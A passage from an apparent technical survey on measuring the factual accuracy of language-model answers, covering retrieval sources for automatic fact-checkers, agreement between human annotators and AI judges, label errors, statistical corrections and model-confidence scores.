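The choice of search program made little difference in these tests. Min and colleagues compared one program that matches words with two that compare meanings, and Inst-LLaMA's score changed by at most 0.7 points. But all three programs searched only the Wikipedia page of the person in the prompt and returned five passages of up to 256 tokens (words or word fragments), which would cover all of a short page. The tests therefore left out the hardest part of the search, finding the right page.

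When a checker has to find the page itself, the wording of the query can greatly affect the results. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* reports that on FEVEROUS-S, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, F1 was 72.6% with separate searches for the people, places and things named in a claim, and 63.5% with the whole claim as the query. On HoVER, the difference was less than one point. Separate searches can also return the wrong pages. A search for the film *East/West* returned East End Park in Leeds and the region of East Vancouver.

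### Wikipedia or the whole web?

Keeping to one page avoids such mix-ups but misses facts recorded elsewhere. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the claim because the film's Wikipedia page confirms it but Flaherty's does not.

Wikipedia as a whole also has gaps. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and searched the web for them. They confirmed three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which they found on Google Books. With so small a sample, the true share of such claims that the web supports could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. If it were 10% for the most obscure people too, ChatGPT's score for them would rise from 16% to at most 24%, so gaps in Wikipedia can't explain most of its low score.

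The same gaps in a source make a larger share of the checker's rejections wrong when the model is more accurate. Suppose the source lacks evidence for 10% of the true claims in an answer and the checker makes no other mistakes. If 40 of 100 claims are true, the checker rejects four true claims and 60 false ones, so 6% of its rejections are wrong. If 95 of 100 are true, it rejects about ten true claims and five false ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are wrong.

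SAFE, a 2024 system, rewrites each claim to stand alone, sends five Google queries about it, and judges it from the search results. SAFE agreed with people on 84% of the 786 biography claims in the test by Zhao and colleagues, compared with 70% for FActScore. However, SAFE took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer, while FActScore took 40 seconds and cost $0.02.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, which runs a single Google search only for claims that a Wikipedia page doesn't support, did better, agreeing with people on 89% of the claims. It took seven minutes and cost $0.07 per answer. The three methods differ not only in their sources but also in other ways, such as how they rewrite claims. The 786 claims also came from only 18 answers, so the lead over SAFE is less certain than it would be with 786 independent claims.

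This kind of fallback also makes false claims more likely to be accepted. The verifier from the earlier examples accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Accepting any claim that passes at least one of two independent checks would raise these rates to 99% and 36%. That reduces the number of wrong verdicts only if more than 64% of the claims are true. The fallback suits GPT-4o's biographies, where most claims are true, but it would have been a poor choice for InstructGPT's.

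A test of FactReasoner compares the sources more directly, because it keeps the answers and the verifier the same. Marinescu and colleagues used a Llama model's answers to 200 questions from Reddit's AskHistorians forum. Llama-3.1-70B then compared each claim with all the passages found for the answer that contained it. The table shows the average number of claims per answer with each verdict.

| Source | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Factual precision |
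| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Google results | 17 | 1 | 3 | 0.76 |

Switching FactReasoner's evidence source from Wikipedia to Google raised factual precision by 31 points, more than the gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI in 2023. Nearly all of the increase came from fewer claims being left undecided. Among decided claims, the share that was supported rose only from about 91% to 94%.

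Marinescu and colleagues attribute the difference to Wikipedia's smaller coverage, but that is probably only part of the reason. The checker retrieved up to three passages per claim from Wikipedia and up to five from Google. It searched Wikipedia with a standard tool, using the claim itself as the query, whereas Google is a much stronger search engine and also finds Wikipedia pages. The Wikipedia search may well have missed support for some of the ten undecided claims. These answers also have no human labels, so we can't tell which score is closer to the truth.

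FActScore's prompt was less sensitive to the change, with precision rising from 0.69 to 0.82. This lower sensitivity doesn't make it more reliable. With Wikipedia, it accepted 15 claims per answer while FactReasoner found support for ten, and Marinescu and colleagues suspect that it accepted some of them by mistake.

*FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be more factual, replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE for answers about objects such as places and products. The two versions had a correlation of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones, and the paper concluded that the source made very little difference. These correlations suggest that the two sources rank answers similarly, but they don't show that the scores are similar. A checker that found support for exactly half as many claims in every answer would have a correlation of 1 with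 the original. Longer answers also tend to have more supported claims whatever the source, which raises the correlation.

### Do whole pages help?

A web search returns a list of links with a short extract, or snippet, from each page. SAFE and VeriScore judge claims from these snippets alone. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, found that snippets averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged 7,054.

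Search snippets can omit or distort relevant evidence. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays because the snippets gave only his birth date and a few film titles, although several paragraphs on his Wikipedia page describe his stage career. SAFE also rejected the true claim that *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations. In one snippet, "50 nominations", the film's total for all awards, appeared right before "Academy Awards, USA", and SAFE's searches kept returning that snippet.

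FaStfact downloads the whole pages, splits them into passages, and gives the verifier the ones that best match the claim's wording. Wan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. The snippets contained growth rates for other periods, so VeriScore's verdict was "not enough evidence". The full pages included a table of yearly sales, and FaStfact correctly marked the claim as refuted.

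The verifier was right to reject the claim that sales grew by an average of 27% a year, but its reasoning was weak. It calculated that growth had fallen from 59% in the first year to 14% in the last and concluded that this contradicted the claim, although uneven growth can still average 27% a year. The claim is false because sales rose from 297 million to 1,424 million, which is about 37% a year.

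Wan and colleagues then compared several systems on 400 answers, using a version of the F1@K score that also penalises too many claims. FaStfact gave an average of 0.780, close to the human reference of 0.792, while VeriScore gave 0.899 and SAFE 0.960. This doesn't show that whole pages are better than snippets, because FaStfact also extracts claims differently and annotators created the reference by reviewing FaStfact's own output. If missing evidence had been the main problem with snippets, the other systems' scores should have been too low, but they were too high. FaStfact's scores were 0.155 too high on biographies and 0.115 too low on long open-ended answers, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average.

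In their ElementCheck paper, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of evidence in a separate test on sentences from the same collection of answers. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier in every row of the table. When the evidence came from whole pages, it received the five best passages from five pages.

| Evidence | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported sentences caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 snippets | 55.3% | 16.1% |
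| 20 snippets | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| Passages from whole pages | 51.1% | 8.9% |
| 10 snippets and a second search | 70.5% | 52.0% |
| 20 snippets and a second search | 67.0% | 43.2% |
| Passages from whole pages and a second search | 65.6% | 41.4% |

More text made this verifier worse. With 20 snippets instead of 10, it accepted more of the supported sentences (97.0% instead of 94.5%) but also more of the unsupported ones. A likely reason is that longer evidence more often contains something that resembles the claim. A stronger verifier might handle whole pages better. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* found that the best number of documents depends on the claims. On HoVER, where a claim combines facts from several pages, retrieving more documents helped up to a point, while on FEVEROUS-S accuracy fell with more than five.

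The second search, for what the first one left unresolved, helped with every kind of evidence. For most claims, it is probably a better use of effort than reading more of the same results. Reading whole pages helps most when the evidence is in a table or spread over several paragraphs, as with the smartphone sales.

### Sources that conflict, copy or go out of date

FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself, but Wikipedia sometimes does. One biography gave 2009 to 2012 as Tim Fischer's term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. The text of Wikipedia's article on him gave the same dates, but other parts of Wikipedia gave 2008 as the start, and two annotators reached different verdicts.

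Later systems handle conflicting evidence in several ways. VeriScore uses one label, "inconclusive", for both conflicting and missing evidence. FaStfact has a label for each but counts both as "not supported" in its score. ElementCheck treats an unresolved conflict as a lack of information. FactReasoner weighs the passages against each other. With a combined label, readers can't tell whether to search for more evidence or to check which of the conflicting sources is more reliable.

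Counting passages is a poor way to settle a conflict, because several may come from the same source. Eight of the ten passages that FaStfact used for the smartphone claim came from one web page of sales statistics. That page also gave a figure of 43 billion smartphones shipped by manufacturers in 2023, although its table gave 1.34 billion. Its sales figures for 2010 to 2015 seem sound, and a passage from an economics paper gave a similar total for 2015. But a verifier that gives every retrieved passage equal weight would also accept the 43 billion figure.

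A web page can also repeat the error that the checker is supposed to catch. Its author may have used the same unreliable source that the answering model learned from, or may have copied the text from a language model. Such a page entails the false claim, so neither a better search nor a more careful verifier would help. The risk is greater if the answering model searched the web itself, because the checker may then find the same page. A citation in the answer isn't much reassurance either, since PerplexityAI cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

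One remedy is to trust some sources less. In FactReasoner's formula, a passage that entails a claim with probability 0.95 gives the claim a confidence of 0.94 if the passage is 99% likely to be true, but only 0.66 if it is 50% likely. Someone still has to decide how reliable each website is, and Marinescu and colleagues gave all their sources the same high reliability.

The web changes, so a checker that searches it can give the same answer different scores in different months. *VeriFact* (2025) stores complete web pages with its test questions so that later evaluations can use the same evidence. But stored pages go out of date. FActScore's copy of Wikipedia is from 1 April 2023, and a checker that still used it would find no support for true claims about later events. That would lower newer models' scores for stating more recent facts. A fixed copy is better than the live web for comparing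 models on older facts, but worse for checking whether a claim is true today.

### What does it mean if nothing turns up?

A verdict of "not supported" can mean that the source contradicts the claim or that it lacks information about it. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims in a single sentence each. For example, PerplexityAI dated Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 2023, but Wikipedia dates it to 2020. For the seven claims like Julia Faye's film credit, annotators relied mostly on the absence of information in Wikipedia.

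How much such silence counts against a claim depends on how often we would expect it for true and for false claims. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{false})}$$

Finding no evidence for or against a claim lowers the probability that it is true only if this happens more often with false claims than with true ones. Suppose that 60% of claims are true, and that a checker mistakenly finds a contradiction for 2% of true claims and support for 2% of false ones. The table uses invented but plausible rates for three kinds of claim about a well-known actor.

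| Kind of claim | Support found if true | Contradiction found if false | Chance of being true if supported | If nothing is found | If contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth year | 90% | 90% | 99% | 60% | 3% |
| Film credit | 90% | 5% | 99% | 11% | 38% |
| Gift to charity | 20% | 5% | 94% | 56% | 38% |

Failing to find a person's birth year is no evidence for or against a claimed year. A page that gives the year would support a true claim and contradict a false one, so finding neither support nor contradiction means only that no such page turned up. The other two rows quantify the difference between Julia Faye's film credit and Kang Ji-hwan's donations. The lack of any mention is strong evidence against a film credit but hardly any evidence against a donation.

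In the column for contradicted claims, a birth year is almost certainly false, but a film credit still has a 38% chance of being true. Sources rarely contradict false film credits, so a large share of the contradictions the checker finds are mistakes, such as relying on a passage about another actor. The band gaps that Polat and colleagues checked are an extreme case, since most of the flagged values were correct.

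A checker with only two labels hides these differences. Under the same assumptions, a birth year marked "not supported" has a 13% chance of being true. That figure is an average over claims with a 60% chance of being true and claims with a 3% chance. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* goes further than FActScore and labels a claim "refutes" even when the evidence is insufficient.

Finding no evidence for a claim lowers its probability more when the search was thorough. If further searching raised the chance of finding evidence of a real gift to charity from 20% to 60%, finding nothing would lower the claim's probability to 38% instead of 56%. A checker that reports "nothing found" should therefore also report where it searched.

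Using a separate confidence for each label requires a verifier that can tell whether the evidence contradicts a claim or just doesn't address it, and current verifiers don't do this very consistently. FaStfact's labels matched the annotators' on 92.9% of claims when the options were supported, not supported and irrelevant. Agreement fell to 85.3% when it also had to distinguish refuted claims from those with conflicting or insufficient evidence. On biographies, agreement fell from 87.5% to 68.7%.

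The choice of verifier can matter even more. On the history answers, with the same Wikipedia passages, FactReasoner marked an average of one claim per answer as contradicted when it used Llama-3.1-70B and nine when it used Granite, an 8-billion-parameter model. Both versions marked about ten claims per answer as supported, so they differed mainly in whether they marked the rest as contradicted or undecided.

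## How far can the annotators and AI judges be trusted?

Every test of a verifier compares its verdicts with labels, and the labels can be wrong too. In 2023 people assigned most of the labels, but now a language model often does, and people check a sample at most.

The labellers also answer different questions. FActScore's annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, checked claims only against Wikipedia. The annotators of Factcheck-Bench, a set of checked ChatGPT answers from the same year, used the web to decide whether a claim was true. AI judges differ in the same way. OpenAI's grader searches the web, while other judges see one passage and decide only whether it supports the claim.

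### Why fact-checkers disagree

For about 10% of the people in FActScore's data, or around 18 biographies per system, two annotators labelled the same claims. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Two people would sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random with their usual frequencies. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In ChatGPT's biographies, 58.3% of claims were supported, 32.1% not supported and 9.7% irrelevant, so $P_e$ = 0.583² + 0.321² + 0.097² = 0.45 and κ = (0.90 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.93 for InstructGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. These values assume that both annotators used the three labels in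 these proportions, that the 18 or so biographies are typical, and that the published agreement covers all three labels.

Min and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed. In about 70% of the cases, it was debatable whether Wikipedia supported the claim, and another 21% were mistakes. These percentages fit a sample of only 19 cases, so the 21% may be four claims.

One debatable claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. Wikipedia's article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" and mentions his 1931 patent for a metal detector, but it also says that Alexander Graham Bell had invented one in 1881. In a typical mistake, one annotator missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed because this was in a table on the England team's page. More careful work would prevent disagreements caused by such mistakes, but not those over debatable claims.

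Even when few labels are wrong overall, a rare label can be unreliable. Three of 30 "not supported" labels for PerplexityAI were annotation errors. Only about 12% of its claims had that label, so errors of this kind would affect roughly 1% of all its claims but a tenth of those labeled "not supported".

The annotators also changed the machine-generated claims, merging 34% and splitting 18%. They therefore found the automatic split too fine more often than too coarse. Min and colleagues calculated their verifiers' F1 scores on the corrected claims, so the scores leave out any errors that automatic splitting would add.

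### Factcheck-Bench

For *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) had ten annotators, from master's students to professors, label 94 ChatGPT answers containing 678 claims. They worked in pairs, first labelling alone and then discussing their differences, with a third person joining in for difficult cases. If they still couldn't agree, the team discarded the case. This procedure makes the labels more reliable, but it removes some of the debatable material that a checker would meet in practice.

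The labels cover eight steps, from splitting the answer to rewriting it without its errors, so that researchers can see which step of a checker fails. ChatGPT and the annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 checkable sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those 66. The two sets of claims had nearly the same wording for the other 211 sentences, partly because the annotators edited ChatGPT's claims instead of writing their own.

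A program retrieved five passages for each of the 661 checkable claims. For a third of the claims, the annotators couldn't reach a verdict from these passages and had to search by hand. They had to do this more often for false claims, which a checker most needs to catch, than for true ones (76 of 159, or 48%, compared with 125 of 472, or 26%).

The best automatic checker, which used GPT-4 and Google, had an F1 of 0.63 for finding false claims. It caught 80% of them, but 48% of the claims it rejected were true. FActScore's verifiers scored 0.41 to 0.47, and rejecting every claim would have scored 0.33. These results are for models from 2023.

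Wang and colleagues chose 55 of their 94 answers from a pool of about 1,100 because an automatic version of FActScore had found support for less than 20% of the claims in each. The annotators found errors in only 24 of the 55. Choosing the lowest scores in a large pool also selects the answers on which the checker made the most mistakes, so this result doesn't mean that such a checker is usually wrong. But anyone who uses automatic scores to find the worst answers will run into the same problem.

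### How well do AI judges agree with people?

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors at judging whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on judging whether quotations supported clinical claims, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three other recent models on claims from AI search.

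| Judge | Labels | Agreement with a person | Agreement between two people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 56% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 89% and 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 80% to 95% | 88% |

GPT-4o's 56% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33. It was also more lenient than the assessors, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with their 35%. Its scores for whole systems agreed much better with the human scores, ranking the 45 systems in nearly the same order (Kendall's τ above 0.79).

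Thakur and colleagues then had another person recheck 537 of the disagreements. This person agreed with GPT-4o in about half of them and with the original assessor in about a third. Assessors had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew. In one case, an assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that two people were 19, although the passage gave both ages.

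Thakur and colleagues see this as evidence that AI judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The evidence is fairly weak because it depends on one person, who chose "full support" for half of the pairs and so seems even more lenient than GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-405B also agreed with GPT-4o, but both models labelled about half of the pairs "partial support", so they may share a tendency to choose that label.

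The newer judges do about as well as a second human annotator, though on small samples and partly easier tasks. Some are strict and others lenient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed with one annotator on six of 70 pairs and with the other on eight, and its label was stricter every time. Among the other three judges, GPT-5.2 was strict with borderline claims and Grok 4.1 Fast was lenient. All three agreed with one annotator on at least 90% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. Part of that gap may exist because the two annotators mostly labelled different claims, but the choice of annotator seems to matter about as much as the choice of judge.

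Agreement is lower on harder material. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two AI judges rated how well the evidence supported each of 100 biomedical outputs. The sample was weighted toward difficult cases, and at least three of the four raters gave the same rating for only 45% of the outputs.

*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, found that a person and its AI judge disagreed most on whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. Its program therefore changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

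An AI judge's performance also depends on its prompt. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) added nine worked examples to the instructions, which improved the performance of all but one of the language models it tested. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 rose from 78.1% to 84.8%, close to the 85.4% that OpenAI's o1 scored without examples. A comparison of judges may therefore partly measure how well the prompt suits each judge.

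Seo and colleagues also looked for bad labels among 1,749 items from 14 collections of human-labelled claims. Four language models judged every item. People then rechecked 344 items where a model had disagreed with the label and three AI graders had accepted its reasons. Of the 1,749 items, 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, for example because the claim rounded a number. Even Factcheck-Bench, with its paired annotators, had eight ambiguous claims among the 100 drawn from it. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the full collections, because they filtered and rebalanced the items first.

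Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items raised o1's F1 from 72.7% to 85.4%. The F1 of MiniCheck, the small verifier, rose less, from 73.4% to 81.2%, and it fell from second place to fifth. The procedure itself probably caused part of this change. People rechecked a label only if a large language model had disagreed with it, so the corrections tended to favour verifiers that judge like large language models. Errors that the labels and all four models shared remained in the data.

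### Do judges favour their own family?

An AI judge may be more lenient with text from its own model family. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a software test. They measured how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met, and divided the rate for its own output by the rate for output from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the judge overlooks failures more often in its own output than in theirs.

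For instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges but statistically significant for only two. For code, it reached 20 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of these verdicts right. A model that misinterprets a problem when it writes the code is likely to repeat the error when it judges the code, so a high ratio need not be favouritism.

The bias also affected scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Criteria about accuracy were less affected than those about communication. In a separate test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that each of eight judges favoured its own model, ranking that model's answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges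 gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Judging whether evidence supports a claim probably leaves less room for such preferences. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge compared items recommended by four language models with entries from a catalogue, without knowing which model had recommended each item. The judge came from the same company as Claude, one of the four models, but showed no sign of a preference. Its net error was −4.1 percentage points on Claude's items and −3.9 on the other models' items.

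### What wrong labels do to a test

Wrong labels make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose that half of the claims in a test are correct, and that a detector ranks every correct claim above every incorrect one. Its true AUROC is 1. Now flip 10% of the labels at random and compare a claim labelled correct with one labelled incorrect:

- In 81% of such pairs (0.9 × 0.9), both labels are right, and the detector ranks the pair as the labels require.
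- In 18%, one label is wrong, so the two claims are really both correct or both incorrect. The detector gets half of these pairs right by luck.
- In 1%, both labels are wrong, and the detector's correct ranking counts as an error.

The measured AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, so no detector can be expected to score higher on this test.

The same share of wrong labels distorts a test more when the model makes few errors. If 900 of 1,000 claims are correct, flipping 10% of the labels leaves the "incorrect" group with 90 correct claims and 90 incorrect ones. A perfect detector's AUROC then drops to 0.74. Newer models make fewer errors, so tests on them need more accurate labels than tests on 2023 models did.

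Random flips keep detectors in the right order, apart from sampling noise. In the balanced test, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes $0.8A + 0.1$, so detectors with 0.80 and 0.75 would score 0.74 and 0.70. But errors that the judge shares with a detector can reverse the order. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 claims are true, and that the judge accepts all of these and 100 false claims based on a popular misconception. Detector X accepts the same 600 claims, while detector Y accepts only the 500 true ones. Each gives a high score to the claims it accepts and a low score to the rest.

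| | True AUROC | AUROC with the judge's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector X, with the same misconception | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Detector Y, with no mistakes | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A larger test wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake on the new claims. The same problem arises when the judge shares a misconception with the answering model and so accepts its errors. Any guarantee about the share of errors among accepted claims also holds only relative to the labels used to calculate it. Using judges from several model families reduces the risk, but a panel from five families still showed some self-preference in tests by Pombal and colleagues.

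### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Knowing these two rates is enough to correct its reported factual precision from 62% to the true 60%: (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and estimate the two error rates from a sample labelled by people. Those estimates are themselves uncertain. With 1,000 judged claims and a labelled sample of 100 true and 100 false ones, their variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 68%. The correction would remove a bias of 2 points but add a margin of error of about 8. Averaging 200 human labels on randomly chosen claims, without the AI judge, would give a slightly smaller margin of about 7.

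Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1. However, the judge in that example accepts 30% of all answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so the corrected accuracy is 0, and cutting the interval off at 0 makes it shorter. If the judge accepted half of all answers, the same formula would require almost 900 labels.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because it divides by the difference between the rates at which the judge accepts true and false claims. If a judge accepts 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones, an error of 1 point in the observed share becomes an error of 10 points in the result.

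The correction also fails if the sample has too few examples of one kind. The study of recommended items had only three labelled examples of films missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

The third problem arises if the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Suppose 60% of model A's claims and 65% of model B's are true, but the verifier accepts only 80% of B's true claims, perhaps because B words them unusually, along with 20% of its false ones. B's observed share is then 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 59%. Correcting it with A's error rates gives 56%, so B seems 4 points worse than A although it is 5 points better.

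In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology exam questions. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the better model lower.

Another estimator starts with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

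$$\text{estimate} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(j_{\text{rest}} - j_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the share of claims that people accept in a random sample, $j_{\text{sample}}$ is the share the judge accepts in the same sample, and $j_{\text{rest}}$ is the share it accepts among the other claims. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels. Suppose that people accept 57% of 200 sampled claims, while the judge accepts 60% of those and 62% of the other 1,000. The sample seems to contain a slightly smaller share of true claims than the rest, so with a weight of 0.6 the estimate rises to 57 + 0.6 × 2 = 58.2%. For the verifier in the example, this narrows the margin of error from 7 points to about 5. Fiedler found in simulations that this estimator stayed fairly reliable even when the judge's error rates differed between models, but it requires labels for each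 model under test.

People should label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. When the assessors in the study by Thakur and colleagues saw GPT-4o's label first, they agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% when they worked from scratch. The two sets of labels covered different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole difference. But if people lean towards the judge's verdict, the judge's measured error rates will be too low and the correction too small.

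None of these methods can settle a debatable claim, because they all treat the human label as the truth. The alternative is to report the disagreement. ChatGPT's FActScore was 58%, and two annotators disagreed on 10% of its claims. If all of those disagreements were about whether a claim counted as supported, both annotators would accept about 53% of the claims and at least one would accept about 63%. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting a single number, and labelling more claims wouldn't make it narrower. Mistakes like the one about Jack Leach should be corrected first, so that the range reflects only real differences in judgement. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* similarly leaves disagreements between its two human raters unresolved, and uses the AI judges only to see how much the results depend on who does the rating.

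## When is the model's own confidence enough?

The probabilities a language model assigns to its words and the variation among its answers both indicate how uncertain it is. These signals are often good enough to pick out the claims most worth checking. They are less reliable as estimates of the probability that a claim is true, and they miss false claims that the model makes every time. Some also take more computation than a search.

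### Five ways to score a claim without looking it up

Take the false claim that Ilse Brandvold, the invented chemist, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of the claim's words, but a word can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to the facts. Suppose that the model has written "She won the Nobel Prize in" and gives the next word these probabilities:

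| Next word | Probability | Compared with "Chemistry" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 0.45 | The word the model wrote |
| chemistry | 0.05 | Same meaning |
| Physics | 0.10 | Contradicts it |
| 1958 | 0.40 | Starts a different claim |

"Chemistry" has a probability of only 0.45, mostly because the model could have given the year first. Only "Physics" reflects doubt about the prize itself. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore proposed *claim-conditioned probability* (CCP), which removes doubt about wording and about which topic comes next:

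$$\text{CCP}(\text{word}) = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradicting meaning})}$$

The word's CCP here is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. An entailment classifier compares the original text with a version that contains the alternative word. Alternatives that entail the original count as having the same meaning, and neutral ones are excluded. The confidence for the whole claim is the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words such as "the" counting as 1. If the only other doubtful word is "Nobel", with a CCP of 0.90, the claim's confidence is 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.75. In one example from the paper, CCP flagged a wrong number of Grammy Awards in a biography of Madonna, while the simple product of probabilities flagged a true claim.

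Unlike CCP, the second method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, only its text. It samples more biographies of Brandvold from the model and measures the share that imply the claim. Suppose that five of ten mention her Nobel Prize in chemistry, four mention no Nobel Prize, and one contradicts the claim that she won it. The share is 0.5. In practice, the score is usually an average of entailment probabilities instead of a count. A variant that measures only the absence of contradiction would give about 0.9, because it counts the four biographies that mention no Nobel Prize as agreement. That seems too high, since few biographies of a winner would leave out a Nobel Prize.

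Graph-based scores also use the other claims in the repeated answers. A program lists every claim in the answers and links each one to the answers that imply it. One such score, closeness centrality, is high for claims that are few links away from the other claims and answers. The table shows an example with three answers and four claims.

| Claim | Answers that imply it | Share | Closeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
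| She was a chemist | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| She was born in Bergen | 1, 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| She won the prize | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| She played the violin | 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

From the prize claim, two answers are one link away and the third is three links away. Two of the other claims are two links away and the violin claim is four, so the distances add up to 13. The smallest possible total is 9, so the prize claim scores 9/13 = 0.69. The Bergen claim appears in as many answers but scores higher, because it shares an answer with the violin claim. The extra information is therefore about which claims occur together, and it isn't obvious that this is much evidence of truth.

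A fourth method is to turn the claim into a question, such as "Which Nobel Prize, if any, did Ilse Brandvold win?", and put it to the model several times without showing it the biography. If the first reply is "Chemistry" and two of the next five match it, the score is 0.4. The fifth method is to ask the model for its confidence in the claim as a number.

### A test of the five models' doubts

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared all of these except CCP. They used 500 prompts for biographies and 400 about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each answered every prompt once and then ten more times. The average answer had about 25 claims.

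The labels follow FActScore's protocol, in which a language model compares each claim with the subject's Wikipedia article. The researchers had first removed subjective claims. Between 65% and 79% of the remaining claims were correct, depending on the model and the dataset. The table gives the range across the five models for one scorer of each type.

| Score | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, biographies |
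| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of repeated answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Graph (closeness) | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Questions about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.09–0.23 |

The best scorer for each model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. The plain share was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations, so the graphs added almost nothing. Going from one repeated answer to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually raised it by less than 0.01.

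Questions did badly partly because many short claims are hard to turn into good questions. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model's answers can then vary even if they are all correct. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but includes the answer in the question.

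Calibration was poor, with an ECE rarely below 0.1. Some graph scores had an ECE above 0.6, mostly because of their scale. PageRank, for example, divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the graph, so with 85 of them the average score is about 0.01. Its ECE for Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore 0.71, close to the share of claims that were correct (0.72). Its AUROC was still 0.77, so recalibration could make the score usable, as it can with a verifier's scores.

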